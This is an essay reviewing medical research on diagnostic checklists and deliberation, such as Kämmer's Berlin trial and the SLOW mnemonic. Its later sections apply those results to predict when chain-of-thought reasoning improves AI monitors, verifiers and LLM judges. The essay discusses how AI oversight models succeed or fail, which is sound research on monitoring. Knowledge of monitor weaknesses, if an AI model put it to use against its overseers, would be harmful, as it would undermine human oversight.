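No group made another attempt without a checklist, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the cases again. But whichever checklist came first, accuracy rose by 5 or 6 percentage points with the content checklist and by 1 or 2 with the process checklist. The researchers also scored the answers out of 15, giving more points for ranking the right diagnosis higher. By that measure, both groups did significantly better with the content checklist than at their first attempt (8.77 against 8.25, and 7.96 against 7.21). Adding the process checklist made no significant difference in either group.

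The gains came from the three harder cases. On the two easier ones, both groups did worse with the content checklist than on their first attempt. The headache checklist had 35 entries, so it showed students who had already found the right diagnosis 34 wrong ones.

The content checklists also contained strong hints. They included all five correct diagnoses and marked each one both as a disease that doctors must not miss and as one that they often do miss. Only six of the 35 entries on the headache list had both marks. A hospital can't guarantee that its checklists will include every patient's disease, let alone mark it.

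### What if the right diagnosis isn't on the list?

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested this with 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. The students diagnosed six simulated patients, all short of breath and all played by the same actor. For each patient they could order any of 30 tests on a computer, such as a chest X-ray. They then gave a final diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 10 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to different instructions:

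- The control group gave only a final diagnosis.
- The prompt group wrote down every diagnosis they considered and ranked them before choosing one.
- The checklist group did the same, but also had a list of 17 possible causes of breathlessness.

Each student in the checklist group received one of two versions of the checklist. One included the right diagnoses for only the first three of the six patients, and the other for only the last three. The researchers warned the students that the right diagnosis might be missing.

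| | Final diagnosis correct | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Average confidence | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | – | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt only | 53% | 69% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Checklist without the answer | 43% | 66% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
| Checklist with the answer | 75% | 89% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

Only the checklist that included the correct diagnosis significantly improved accuracy. The checklist without it may have reduced accuracy, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. After adjusting for case difficulty, Kämmer and colleagues estimate that this second checklist changed accuracy by −3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −15 to +9).

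Students wrote down between three and four diagnoses on average with or without the checklist, but the checklist changed how often the right one was among them. Students given the prompt, which is in effect a one-item process checklist, wrote down the right diagnosis in 69% of cases but chose it in only 53%, so in at least 16% of cases they thought of the right answer and rejected it. Lambe's students in Dublin had the same difficulty.

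Both versions of the checklist raised students' confidence by about 10 points after adjustment. The extra confidence was justified when the answer was on the list, but students whose list omitted it were no more accurate than the control group, so their calibration was worse. If the ratings are read as percentages, the control group was overconfident by about 10 points and students with an incomplete checklist by about 25.

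These results give a rough idea of how complete a checklist has to be. Suppose it contains the right diagnosis in a share q of cases. Its users' expected accuracy is then

0.75q + 0.43(1 − q) = 0.43 + 0.32q

This exceeds the control group's 0.49 when q is above about 19%, and the prompt group's 0.53 when q is above about 31%. Any sensible list of common diseases would exceed both thresholds. But the calculation assumes that accuracy on unlisted diseases stays at 43%, which is probably too optimistic for a real checklist, because the diseases missing from it would mostly be rare ones that doctors are already more likely to overlook. Doctors might also trust a list that nearly always included the answer more than these students trusted one that they knew might not.

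### A trial with real patients

Two researchers at the University of Iowa tested diagnostic checklists with 100 patients in an emergency department and a same-day clinic. They randomly assigned the 14 physicians to use checklists or to work as usual. After examining a patient, physicians in the checklist group usually read a list of possible causes of the main symptom aloud in front of the patient. The lists had 22 entries on average and took 80 seconds to read. A month later, the researchers used medical records and telephone calls to find out whether the original diagnosis had been wrong.

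The average error rate was 11.2% for physicians with checklists and 17.8% for those without. The difference was not significant (p = 0.46), and reading the checklists can explain little of it. Only one of the 53 diagnoses in the checklist group changed from wrong to right. The physician had attributed a patient's swollen legs to kidney failure, but realised after reading the checklist that two drugs were responsible. One correction in 53 diagnoses lowers the error rate by about 2 percentage points, less than a third of the gap. The rest may be chance, or physicians may have thought harder because they knew they were about to read a checklist.

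No correct diagnosis became wrong, and the checklists led to only one extra test. That is reassuring about real clinical use, but fewer than 50 diagnoses were correct to begin with. Even if checklists made 5% of correct diagnoses wrong, about one in ten trials of this size would show no such changes.

The trial also shows how hard it is to count errors outside a laboratory. A patient whose cold turned into a sinus infection counted as misdiagnosed, though the first diagnosis may have been correct at the time. The researchers couldn't reach ten patients and assumed that these patients had been diagnosed correctly. Eight of the ten were in the usual-care group, so this assumption may have made usual care look better than it was. The researchers calculated that a trial would need 230 patients in each group to detect a drop in the error rate from 20% to 10%.

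### Checklists for electrocardiograms

A list of diagnoses suggests answers, while a list of features tells the reader where to look. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, compared a list of features with a process checklist. Their 61 participants were 40 first-year residents and 21 more senior trainees in cardiology. Each wrote an interpretation of 20 ECGs and, after each one, checked it with one of three randomly assigned instructions:

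- The control group simply had to check the interpretation carefully.
- The process checklist had five questions, including "Did I consider the inherent flaws of heuristic thinking?" and "What is the worst case scenario?"
- The content checklist named six features: rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy, ischemia and intervals.

Half of the ECGs contained a trap. Five showed more than one important problem, so that a reader who stopped after finding one would miss the rest. Another five came with a misleading suggestion, such as a nurse's concern about atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in a patient who didn't have it. The researchers counted both missed diagnoses and wrong extra ones as errors. Averaging their results over all 20 ECGs gives these numbers of errors per ECG:

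| | Control | Process checklist | Content checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 1.68 | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| Senior trainees | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

None of the differences between the instructions was significant. Participants did make more errors on the ECGs with traps, but the process checklist gave no particular protection against them.

The first-year residents made somewhat fewer errors with either checklist, but checking their answers can hardly be the reason. Across all groups, participants changed only 97 of their 1,220 interpretations, and those 97 averaged 1.87 errors before the change and 1.86 after. If the checklists did help the residents, it was probably because they remembered the checklist items from earlier ECGs while writing their first interpretations.

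*Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (2013) reported a much better result for a checklist of ECG features. Cardiology trainees made a net 0.39 errors per ECG with the checklist and 1.04 without it. Sibbald and colleagues took their content checklist from that earlier work. They suggest that the 2013 result was better because the ECGs were more complex, which left more errors to correct. They also acknowledge that their own experiment may have been too small.

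A list of features may also help only people who can re-examine the case. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes an experiment in which a checklist for examining the heart raised residents' accuracy from 46% to 51%. The checklist helped only when residents could obtain more information while using it. Timing may matter too. Sibbald and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which people made more errors when they worked through an ECG's features before forming any hypothesis.

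### Reminders about how to think

The most direct attempt to turn "slow down" into a checklist is the SLOW mnemonic, which O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*. Each letter stands for a prompt:

- *Sure*: are you sure, and why?
- *Look*: is anything lacking from the data, and does it all link up?
- *Opposite*: what if the opposite were true?
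- *Worst case*: what is the worst this could be, and what else might explain it?

Medical students and doctors solved ten short cases online, each designed to trigger a particular bias. A random half had to respond to the four prompts after every case. They got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 in the control group (p = 0.49). The mnemonic didn't significantly slow them down either (1,472 seconds in total, compared with 1,359).

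Only about a quarter of the 300 people who started the test gave usable answers, 37 in each group, so the trial was much smaller than planned. O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped for an improvement of 10 percentage points, or one more correct case in ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more, so an improvement that large is still unlikely unless the drop-out distorted the comparison.

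The researchers also interviewed 20 students and doctors who thought aloud as they worked through the cases, most of them using the mnemonic. The interviewees liked it and, in the researchers' judgment, it often led them to reconsider and make safer plans. The contrast with the trial suggests that people's feeling that a checklist helps, or reasoning that sounds more careful, is weak evidence that the checklist reduces errors.

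Another mnemonic had a short-lived effect. Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017), in *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, taught the mnemonic to some of 88 final-year medical students. Those students scored higher than the others in the first half of a test, but not in the second half. The researchers suggest that the time and effort of using the mnemonic cancelled out the benefit. They hadn't assigned students to the groups at random, so existing differences between the groups could also have affected the result.

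### Do checklists cause false alarms in normal cases?

Most of these experiments couldn't show whether a checklist leads people to diagnose disease in healthy patients, because every patient had something wrong. None of Sibbald's 20 ECGs was normal, and all five Japanese cases and all six Berlin cases described a real disease. A checklist that made people suspect disease in every patient could do well on such a test, even if it would send many healthy patients for unnecessary treatment.

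*Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students in the Detection* (Kok, Abed and Robben, 2017) at least included a few normal cases. Forty medical students in Maastricht examined 18 chest X-rays, half of the students with a checklist and half without. The checklist gave common pitfalls and often-missed abnormalities for each body region, such as fractures and deformed ribs for the bones of the trunk.

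On the 13 X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities and students without it found 41.9% (p = 0.04). The difference is about one more abnormality for every four X-rays. On the three X-rays with a single abnormality, the two groups did not differ significantly (27.5% with the checklist and 25.0% without).

But the students earned points for each abnormality they found and lost none for reporting one that wasn't there. The checklist could therefore have raised their scores by making them readier to report abnormalities, without making them better at telling abnormal from normal. Only the two normal X-rays can test this. Students with the checklist correctly called them normal in 15 of 40 readings (37.5%), compared with 13 of 40 (32.5%) for students without it. This shows no increase in false alarms, but the numbers are too small to rule one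 out. Both groups reported abnormalities in most readings of the normal X-rays, perhaps because nearly all the other X-rays they saw were abnormal.

Staal, Zegers and Caljouw-Vos (2022), in *Impact of diagnostic checklists on the interpretation of normal and abnormal electrocardiograms*, addressed the problem more directly. In Rotterdam, 42 first-year residents in general practice read nine ECGs without a checklist. Three were normal, three showed atrial fibrillation, which is fairly easy to recognise, and three showed a poor blood supply to the heart, which is harder. A week later, the residents read the same nine again, using either a process checklist or a content checklist. The researchers scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1:

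| | No checklist | Process checklist, a week later | Content checklist, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Poor blood supply | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Accuracy on normal ECGs didn't fall with either checklist. If anything it rose, though the overall improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The checklists also didn't lead to more unnecessary referrals to a cardiologist. Residents chose the right next step for 56% of the patients with normal ECGs at first and for about 60% with either checklist, and nearly all of their mistakes with these patients were needless referrals.

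The experiment's main weakness is that no group reread the ECGs without a checklist. The residents had already seen all nine, and they took 45 seconds less per ECG the second time, which suggests some of the improvement came from practice. Practice could also have hidden a small rise in false alarms. The results are evidence against a large increase, but they don't show that checklists are harmless on normal cases.

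Staal and colleagues also report that checklists improved the residents' calibration, but their evidence is weak for calibration as defined here. The share of the variation in accuracy between residents that was associated with confidence rose from 14% to 40% at the second reading. This means that confidence tracked accuracy more closely from one resident to another, but residents could still be much more or less confident than their accuracy justified. The average gap between each resident's confidence and accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.55), and the fall in overconfidence was borderline (p = 0.055).

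### Which checklists have the best record?

*Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, by Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, reviewed 30 articles published up to February 2022. Only 14 measured whether a checklist reduced errors. Of these, seven reported an improvement, six reported none and one had mixed results.

The reviewers found better results for checklists that included *tasks*, such as taking a patient's history or measuring the intervals on an ECG. Five of seven studies of these reported fewer errors, compared with four of ten for checklists that addressed *cognitive* processes. This doesn't show that content checklists work better than process checklists, because the cognitive group includes both lists of possible diagnoses, such as the Japanese checklist, and reminders about bias, such as the SLOW mnemonic. The task and cognitive groups also overlap, and with so few studies the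 difference could easily be due to chance.

The design of the studies seems to matter at least as much. Four of the five studies that compared the same people before and after using a checklist reported a significant improvement, but only two of the six randomised trials did. Before-and-after studies can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of a second look, and the physicians in *Think Twice* improved slightly without a checklist. One of the two successful randomised trials was Kok's. In the other, people given a checklist for ECGs corrected 27% of their errors, while those without it corrected 4%. This is good evidence that a list of features can achieve more than a second look, although Sibbald and colleagues later failed to find such an effect.

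AHRQ considers content checklists more promising than process checklists but calls the evidence thin. It also says experiments may overstate the benefit of both, partly because researchers tend to choose difficult cases, which leave more room for improvement than the cases most doctors see. Researchers also make participants use the checklist every time, whereas doctors at work may use it inconsistently. And most participants have been students or residents, who may need reminders more than experts do. Kok and colleagues cite an experiment in which a checklist disrupted the way experienced radiologists normally read chest X-rays.

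## Why are the medical results mixed, and what do they predict for AI overseers?

Deliberation corrected some diagnoses in some experiments and did not help in others. Researchers have two main explanations for why doctors make diagnostic errors, and each implies that deliberation should help in different circumstances.

According to the *bias account*, most errors come from fast thinking. Doctors use mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes mislead them, as in availability bias. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, has described many such biases and recommends that doctors learn to recognise them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman similarly advises people in general to learn to notice when intuition is likely to fail, then slow down and reason the problem through. This advice assumes the doctor already knows enough to find the right answer.

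According to the *knowledge account*, doctors make errors mainly because they lack the relevant knowledge or can't bring it to mind. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, 2024) defends this view and argues that slow thinking produces errors too. For example, a doctor who suspects pneumonia may spend several minutes reading every new test result as support for it. On this account, slowing down helps only when it brings useful knowledge to mind.

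The two accounts disagree on three questions that researchers can test:

| | Bias account | Knowledge account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do doctors who know more make fewer errors? | No, because shortcuts mislead experts too | Yes | Senior residents usually do better than junior ones, but accuracy falls slightly with years in practice |
| Does hurrying cause errors? | Yes, because it leaves less time for slow thinking | Very little | Ordinary instructions to hurry make almost no difference, but severe time pressure has harmed novices |
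| What corrects errors? | Recognising biases and slowing down | Specific knowledge about the case | Teaching doctors about biases has not reduced errors in the few experiments that checked; content checklists and structured reflection have had modest success |

The evidence mostly favours the knowledge account, though the table presents an extreme form of the bias account, whose supporters could accept that knowledge also matters. The knowledge account also explains much of what the trials found. Reflection helped residents with complex cases but did not help students, who probably knew too little to benefit. The Berlin checklist helped only when it included the right diagnosis.

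The best evidence for the bias account comes from reviews of real mistakes. One review of 100 diagnostic errors attributed only about 3% of them to missing knowledge and most of the rest to faulty reasoning. But reviewers know how each case ended, which can affect how they judge the reasoning. In another study, experts looking for biases in doctors' reasoning hardly agreed on which ones were present, and they found about twice as many when the same reasoning had led to a wrong diagnosis rather than a correct one.

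Doctors who lack relevant knowledge can also be more susceptible to bias. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) tried to induce availability bias in 62 residents in Rotterdam. They then gave the residents two seconds per answer to show whether they knew which findings distinguish similar-looking diseases. On the four cases designed to trigger the bias, the less knowledgeable half gave the tempting wrong diagnosis an average of 0.97 times, compared with 0.35 for the more knowledgeable half. On the other four cases, the two halves hardly differed (0.61 and 0.52). Both halves spent about 79 seconds on a biased case, so the more knowledgeable residents didn't resist the bias by thinking longer.

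The residents who knew more may have differed in other ways too, but the Brazilian experiment on "immunising" doctors supports the same conclusion with random assignment. Mamede and colleagues had residents compare similar diseases and gave them feedback, so the protective exercise in that experiment taught knowledge.

### Do misled doctors think too little?

A misleading detail could cause an error in two ways. The doctor might accept the first plausible diagnosis and stop looking, which researchers call *premature closure*. Or the detail might bring to mind a wrong diagnosis that competes with the right one, and the doctor sometimes chooses it. Premature closure should make doctors faster, whereas competition should make them slower.

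*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each student diagnosed 12 written cases. Four contained no distracting detail, four had one at the beginning and four had one at the end, and the researchers varied which version of each case a student saw. In one case, a man with cirrhosis of the liver mentions that he had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago. A student who diagnosed a return of the cancer had been misled by this detail.

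| | No distracting detail | Detail at the beginning | Detail at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Share of diagnoses that matched the distraction | 13% | 33% | 30% |
| Reading time per word | 0.49 s | 0.44 s | 0.46 s |

When the distraction came at the beginning, students spent about 5 seconds less per 100 words, a significant difference that is consistent with premature closure. But a distraction at the end misled them almost as often without significantly reducing their reading time, so people can fall for a distraction without cutting their reading short. The instructions may also have encouraged premature closure, since they told students to work as quickly as possible and that first impressions are often correct.

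The Rotterdam residents, by contrast, spent slightly longer on cases designed to trigger a bias (79.4 seconds versus 75.6). They were more experienced, and the bias came from an earlier case rather than from a detail in the same one. Misleading information can therefore make people either faster or slower, so time spent on a case is a poor sign of whether someone has been misled.

The students scored only 0.27 even without a distraction, so a remedy that removed the distraction's whole effect would still have left them wrong in most cases. This is what we would expect if they didn't know enough.

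### Five predictions

The five predictions below are inferences from the results of these medical studies, none of which was designed to make predictions about AI. Some have much better support than others.

1. A bare instruction to think carefully will add little. Norman's careful residents were no more accurate than his quick ones, and the SLOW mnemonic didn't help either. The bias account implies the opposite, so a large benefit from such an instruction would be evidence that models' errors resemble the ones Kahneman describes.
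2. Deliberation will help most when first verdicts are often wrong and the evidence needed to correct them is in view. The first condition follows from the formula for repaired and spoiled answers. The second follows from the knowledge account. For an AI overseer, "in view" means that the evidence is in the prompt or that the model reliably knows it.
3. Specific content will help more than general reminders. A monitor should gain more from a list of actions that have caused damage before than from the question "what else could go wrong?" The Japanese comparison of the two kinds of checklist supports this, but the ECG experiments mostly don't.
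4. Extra scrutiny of sound items will add false alarms. This has the weakest medical support. Reflection led the Dublin students to abandon more right diagnoses than they corrected wrong ones, and the 35-item headache list seemed to hurt on easy cases. But in the only experiments that included healthy patients, checklists didn't noticeably increase false alarms.
5. Confidence will be a poor guide to which items need a second look. Residents have proved poor judges of their own accuracy, and a checklist without the right answer made students more confident but no more accurate.

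### How are AI overseers unlike doctors?

Doctors can't switch deliberation off. Even the residents whom Norman told to be quick spent 69 seconds on each case. A language model without a chain of thought is much more limited, because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If its first word is the verdict, it has to reach that verdict in a fixed number of steps. When it writes out intermediate results, it can read them back and build on them. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, cite theoretical work suggesting that this lets models carry out calculations in which each step depends on the last. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares writing out intermediate results to a person doing mathematics in a notebook.

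Turning reasoning on could therefore help a model far more than slowing down helps a doctor, at least when checking an item takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, as in tracing a value through a long program. The first prediction applies only to models that already reason and are also told to be careful.

However, generating more text doesn't necessarily improve answers. When Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation grew longer. Deliberation is also unnecessary for some problems that seem to need it. The cognitive reflection test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* found that ChatGPT models solved most of them even when told to give the shortest possible answer.

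A second difference is that developers can run a model on the same item many times, with no memory of earlier runs. They can flag the item only if, say, at least 15 of 20 runs flag it, or read off the probability the model gives each verdict and set any threshold. This matters for the fourth prediction because if deliberation only makes an overseer more suspicious, developers can fully offset the effect by raising the threshold, but they can't repair worse discrimination that way.

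Random variation in a model's output also complicates counts of repaired and spoiled verdicts, because some verdicts will change even if nobody asks the model to reconsider. To measure the effect of deliberation, researchers should rerun the original prompt as well and count the verdicts that change.

Finally, most monitors answer yes or no, whereas doctors choose among many diagnoses. Reversing a wrong yes-or-no verdict makes it right, so errors should be easier for monitors to correct than for doctors. But random reversals would still lower the accuracy of a monitor that is usually right. Critics are more like doctors, because they have to say what the fault is.

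### Has human psychology predicted AI failures before?

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used psychology to look for tasks on which a chain of thought makes models worse. They chose six tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words, then adapted them for AI models. The results for GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time, were:

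| Task | Answering directly | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a string of letters follows the same hidden grammar as 15 examples | 87.5% right | 64.4% right |
| Pick out a face from five similar ones | 64% right | 51% right |
| Learn to classify ten vehicles when the obvious rule has exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Judge whether two statements contradict each other (one of three datasets) | 53% right | 94% right |
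| Choose how much water to put in a cup so that it reaches the rim at a given tilt | 38% right | 40% right |
| Choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features (easiest version) | 80% right | 87% right |

The grammar task is the closest to an overseer's work, because the model had to identify flawed strings. Liu and colleagues created the flaws by changing one letter in half of the test strings. Of the eight models tested both with and without a chain of thought, seven did worse with it. GPT-4o's own 23-point drop is better evidence than the 36-point gap the paper reports between o1-preview and GPT-4o, which are different models. Liu and colleagues report only accuracy for this task, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from worse discrimination and how much from a shifted threshold for calling a string flawed.

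In the vehicle task, an obvious feature predicted the right category for eight vehicles in ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o kept relying on the obvious feature and plateaued at about eight in ten correct. When the researchers told models to match the licence plates, using a chain of thought no longer put them at a disadvantage. That fits the third prediction, since the instruction specified what to look at.

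The human results did not predict the models' results on the other three tasks, and Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for each. The people in the contradiction experiment had no training in logic, whereas models are trained on a great deal of it. People do better at the cup task when they imagine tilting the cup, but models have no experience of movement. And people can't remember dozens of apartment features, while a model has them all in its prompt. These explanations are plausible, but one can usually find some difference between people and models after a prediction fails.

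The contradiction task also fits the second prediction. GPT-4o scored near chance (50%) when it answered directly and improved greatly with a chain of thought. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best direct score, 73%, but fell to 68% with a chain of thought.

Liu and colleagues tested whether using human psychology to choose tasks finds failures better than chance. They compared their 50 results with 378 from an earlier review of chain-of-thought experiments. None of 100,000 random samples of 50 results from the review had as large an average drop in accuracy. This comparison overstates the certainty, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and different models tend to have similar results on the same task. Still, three of the six tasks showed large drops, so human psychology is a useful way to decide what to test.

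### Do the failures persist in later models?

Later experiments confirm that a chain of thought can hurt when a model has to learn a pattern from examples. Zheng and colleagues gave 16 models nine sets of such problems, and direct answers were more accurate by 5.1 percentage points on average. Training models to reason did not remove the problem. On three of the sets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 26.5% by answering directly, with less than a tenth as much text.

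In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked models to work out the hidden rules of games from records of play. On one unusual chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o scored 55–65%, while reasoning models scored less than 25%. But this compares different models, and some of the reasoning models were much smaller than their non-reasoning counterparts.

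Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of why reasoning can hurt. Each step shifts the model's current answer by an amount that depends partly on how wrong it is and partly on chance:

new error = (1 − γα) × old error + γ × noise

Here α is how well the step addresses the actual problem, and γ is how strongly the model reacts to what it finds. Jin and colleagues conclude that error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer. This follows from their equation only if the quality of the steps changes along the way. If every step is equally useful and equally noisy, the average squared error moves steadily toward a fixed level, so poor first answers get better and very good ones get worse. This is the second prediction applied to answers that vary in how wrong they are.

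Other results are less clear. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped models understand what people mean in social situations but made them worse at some questions about everyday physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) linked longer reasoning to failure on questions about what other people believe or intend. Difficulty could explain that link, since hard questions can lead to both longer reasoning and more failures, as hard cases can for doctors. But limiting the length of the reasoning also reduced the failures, so difficulty may not be the full explanation.

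Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, extended Liu's idea to stereotypes. If models absorb stereotypes the way they learn an artificial grammar, reasoning should disrupt both. The researchers asked models to pair words such as "career" and "family" with men's or women's names, and scored the bias from −1 to 1. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's only from 0.52 to 0.49. Reasoning also did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative associations of the neutral word "cause", although the theory predicted that it would. Training against social bias may therefore explain the improvement better than the comparison with human learning does.

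In the most recent test, *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) asked models questions about images, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. On the main set of questions, a short chain of thought significantly reduced the accuracy of six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 percentage points. On three sets of overlapping shapes, chain of thought corrected 2,502 answers from seven open models but made 3,014 correct answers wrong. More than half of these new errors followed from a false description that the model itself had written.

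Once these models had described an image, they largely stopped using it. Zhang mirrored photographs left to right, which shifted direct answers by an average of 70 points on a scale where 100 means the answers always follow the image. The shift was only 3 points when Zhang kept the model's written description of the original photograph.

A chain of thought did not hurt the performance of the six leading closed models that Zhang tested. Three of them, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon, followed the image even when it contradicted their own earlier description. In 2024, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that a chain of thought made leading models worse at recognising faces. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that newer models have overcome the problem, but a failure in one generation of models may be gone in the next.

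## On which tasks does reasoning before the verdict help an AI overseer?

Checking work step by step can expose an error that a direct verdict misses. Take a school mathematics problem about Carol, who writes a song in four hours, records it in half that time and edits it for 90 minutes. The question is what percentage of her time went on editing. One wrong solution runs like this:

1. Recording took half of 4 hours, or 2 hours.
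2. The whole job took 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5 hours.
3. Editing took (90 / 7.5) × 100 = 12% of the time.

Step 3 divides minutes by hours. Editing really took 1.5 of the 7.5 hours, which is 20%.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, gave this solution to two *verifiers*, which are judges that estimate whether a solution is correct. One scored the solution immediately, giving it an 84% chance of being correct. The other checked each step in writing before answering, and its average score over 32 separate checks of the solution was 25%.

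The wrong answer of 12% looks reasonable, so it is easy to accept at a glance. The reasoning verifier could check the solution in small pieces. At step 3, it worked out the step itself and wrote down 20%, which made the mismatch with the solution's 12% easy to spot. The check also needed almost no outside knowledge, because step 2 had already converted 90 minutes into 1.5 hours.

A single written check is not very reliable, though. If 8 of 32 checks confidently accepted the solution and 24 confidently rejected it, the average would be almost exactly 25%, as it was here. On a harder problem, about the equation of a line, the average was 43.8%, which would mean that 14 of the 32 checks overlooked a slip in the algebra. If so, an overseer that ran only one check would miss the first error a quarter of the time and the second nearly half the time.

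### The first reasoning verifiers

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained small models from Google's Gemma family to write a check before giving a score. Researchers at the time usually trained verifiers to give only a score. In the tests, a larger model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked one to submit. The table gives the share of problems solved with each verifier on four mathematics tests. Both verifiers had trained only on grade-school problems.

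| | One solution, no verifier | Direct verifier picks | Reasoning verifier picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement came from having several solutions and a verifier of any kind. On abstract algebra, the direct verifier added 12.1 points and written checks added another 3.5. But written checks helped more on the harder tests, as one would expect if they are most useful when first verdicts are often wrong.

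This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two verifiers started from similar models but had different training, and the reasoning verifier's score was an average over 32 checks. On college mathematics, though, even one check could beat the direct verifier. The training mattered a great deal. When the researchers merely prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro to verify solutions step by step, it did worse than the Gemma verifiers, even though it was a more capable model than any of them and had the same 32 votes.

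Gemini, a language model, wrote sample checks using a reference solution, and the researchers kept those that reached the right verdict as training examples. Without the reference solution, many poor checks passed this filter, because a yes-or-no verdict is right half the time by luck. Training the verifiers to solve problems as well as check solutions also improved their checking, although too much training on solving could make it worse.

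### The same judge with reasoning on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran a cleaner comparison. They used three small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which can answer with reasoning on or off, and kept the content of the prompt the same. The judge read two responses to a request and chose the better one. The pairs came from RewardBench, a standard test for judges, and the judge saw each pair in both orders. Accuracy changed as follows when the researchers turned reasoning on:

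| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary chat | Chat with subtle differences | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64% → 83% | 45% → 47% | 48% → 48% | 52% → 70% |
| 1.7 billion | 86% → 93% | 47% → 60% | 72% → 72% | 66% → 87% |
| 4 billion | 95% → 96% | 60% → 79% | 84% → 88% | 77% → 96% |

Reasoning helped all three models a lot on mathematics and code but hardly helped on safety, where the judge has to decide, for example, whether a refusal was appropriate. On safety, a written rubric worked better than reasoning for the two larger models.

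The judge has to prefer one of the two responses, so becoming more suspicious of both can't raise its score on this test. The gains therefore reflect better discrimination, not a shifted threshold. For a choice between two items, d′, which measures discrimination, is roughly √2 × z(accuracy). On mathematics and code, the largest model's d′ rose from about 1.0 to 2.5, but on safety it rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6.

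Without reasoning, the largest model's verdict often depended on the order of the responses. In a sample of the test, it chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order in only 76% of the mathematics and code pairs. In the other 24%, one verdict was right and one was wrong, which accounts for 12 percentage points of error, about half of the model's total. With reasoning, it chose the same response in 96% of pairs.

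Reasoning helped the judge far more than a similar amount of extra computation without reasoning. When Jayarao and colleagues turned reasoning on, the largest model used about 2.5 times the computation and its accuracy on mathematics and code rose by 19 points. When they instead ran it without reasoning several times per pair and combined the verdicts, computation tripled but accuracy rose by less than one point.

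The larger models also gained more from reasoning. On mathematics and code, it corrected at least 39% of the smallest model's wrong verdicts, 62% of the middle one's and 83% of the largest one's. These figures are minimums because they assume that reasoning made no right verdicts wrong. A chain of thought lets a model work through a check, but the model must be able to do each step correctly.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirm the pattern in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, using Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and three sets of test pairs, including RewardBench. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code, where it also gave the largest gain for the extra computation. On safety and factual knowledge, it helped little and sometimes made the verdicts worse. Qwen3's developers had trained it to reason by solving problems, not by judging other models' answers, so the skill seems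 to carry over to judging.

The researchers then read individual cases to see why the results differed, and describe three patterns:

- Reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, such as an intermediate step or the consistency of an argument.
- It was redundant when the better response was obvious on the surface. On short factual questions the two modes usually agreed.
- It did harm when the judge widened the scope of the evaluation and brought in considerations that were beside the point.

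These are impressions from examples, and the researchers didn't test them separately. But the third pattern fits another of their results. An ideal judge that knew when to use each mode would have been more accurate than one that always reasoned, so reasoning must have led to the wrong verdict in some cases that the direct judge got right. The larger models had less to gain from choosing between modes because their direct verdicts were already better. For the same reason, the large gains in these experiments may not extend to today's leading models, which are far more capable than any Qwen3 model tested.

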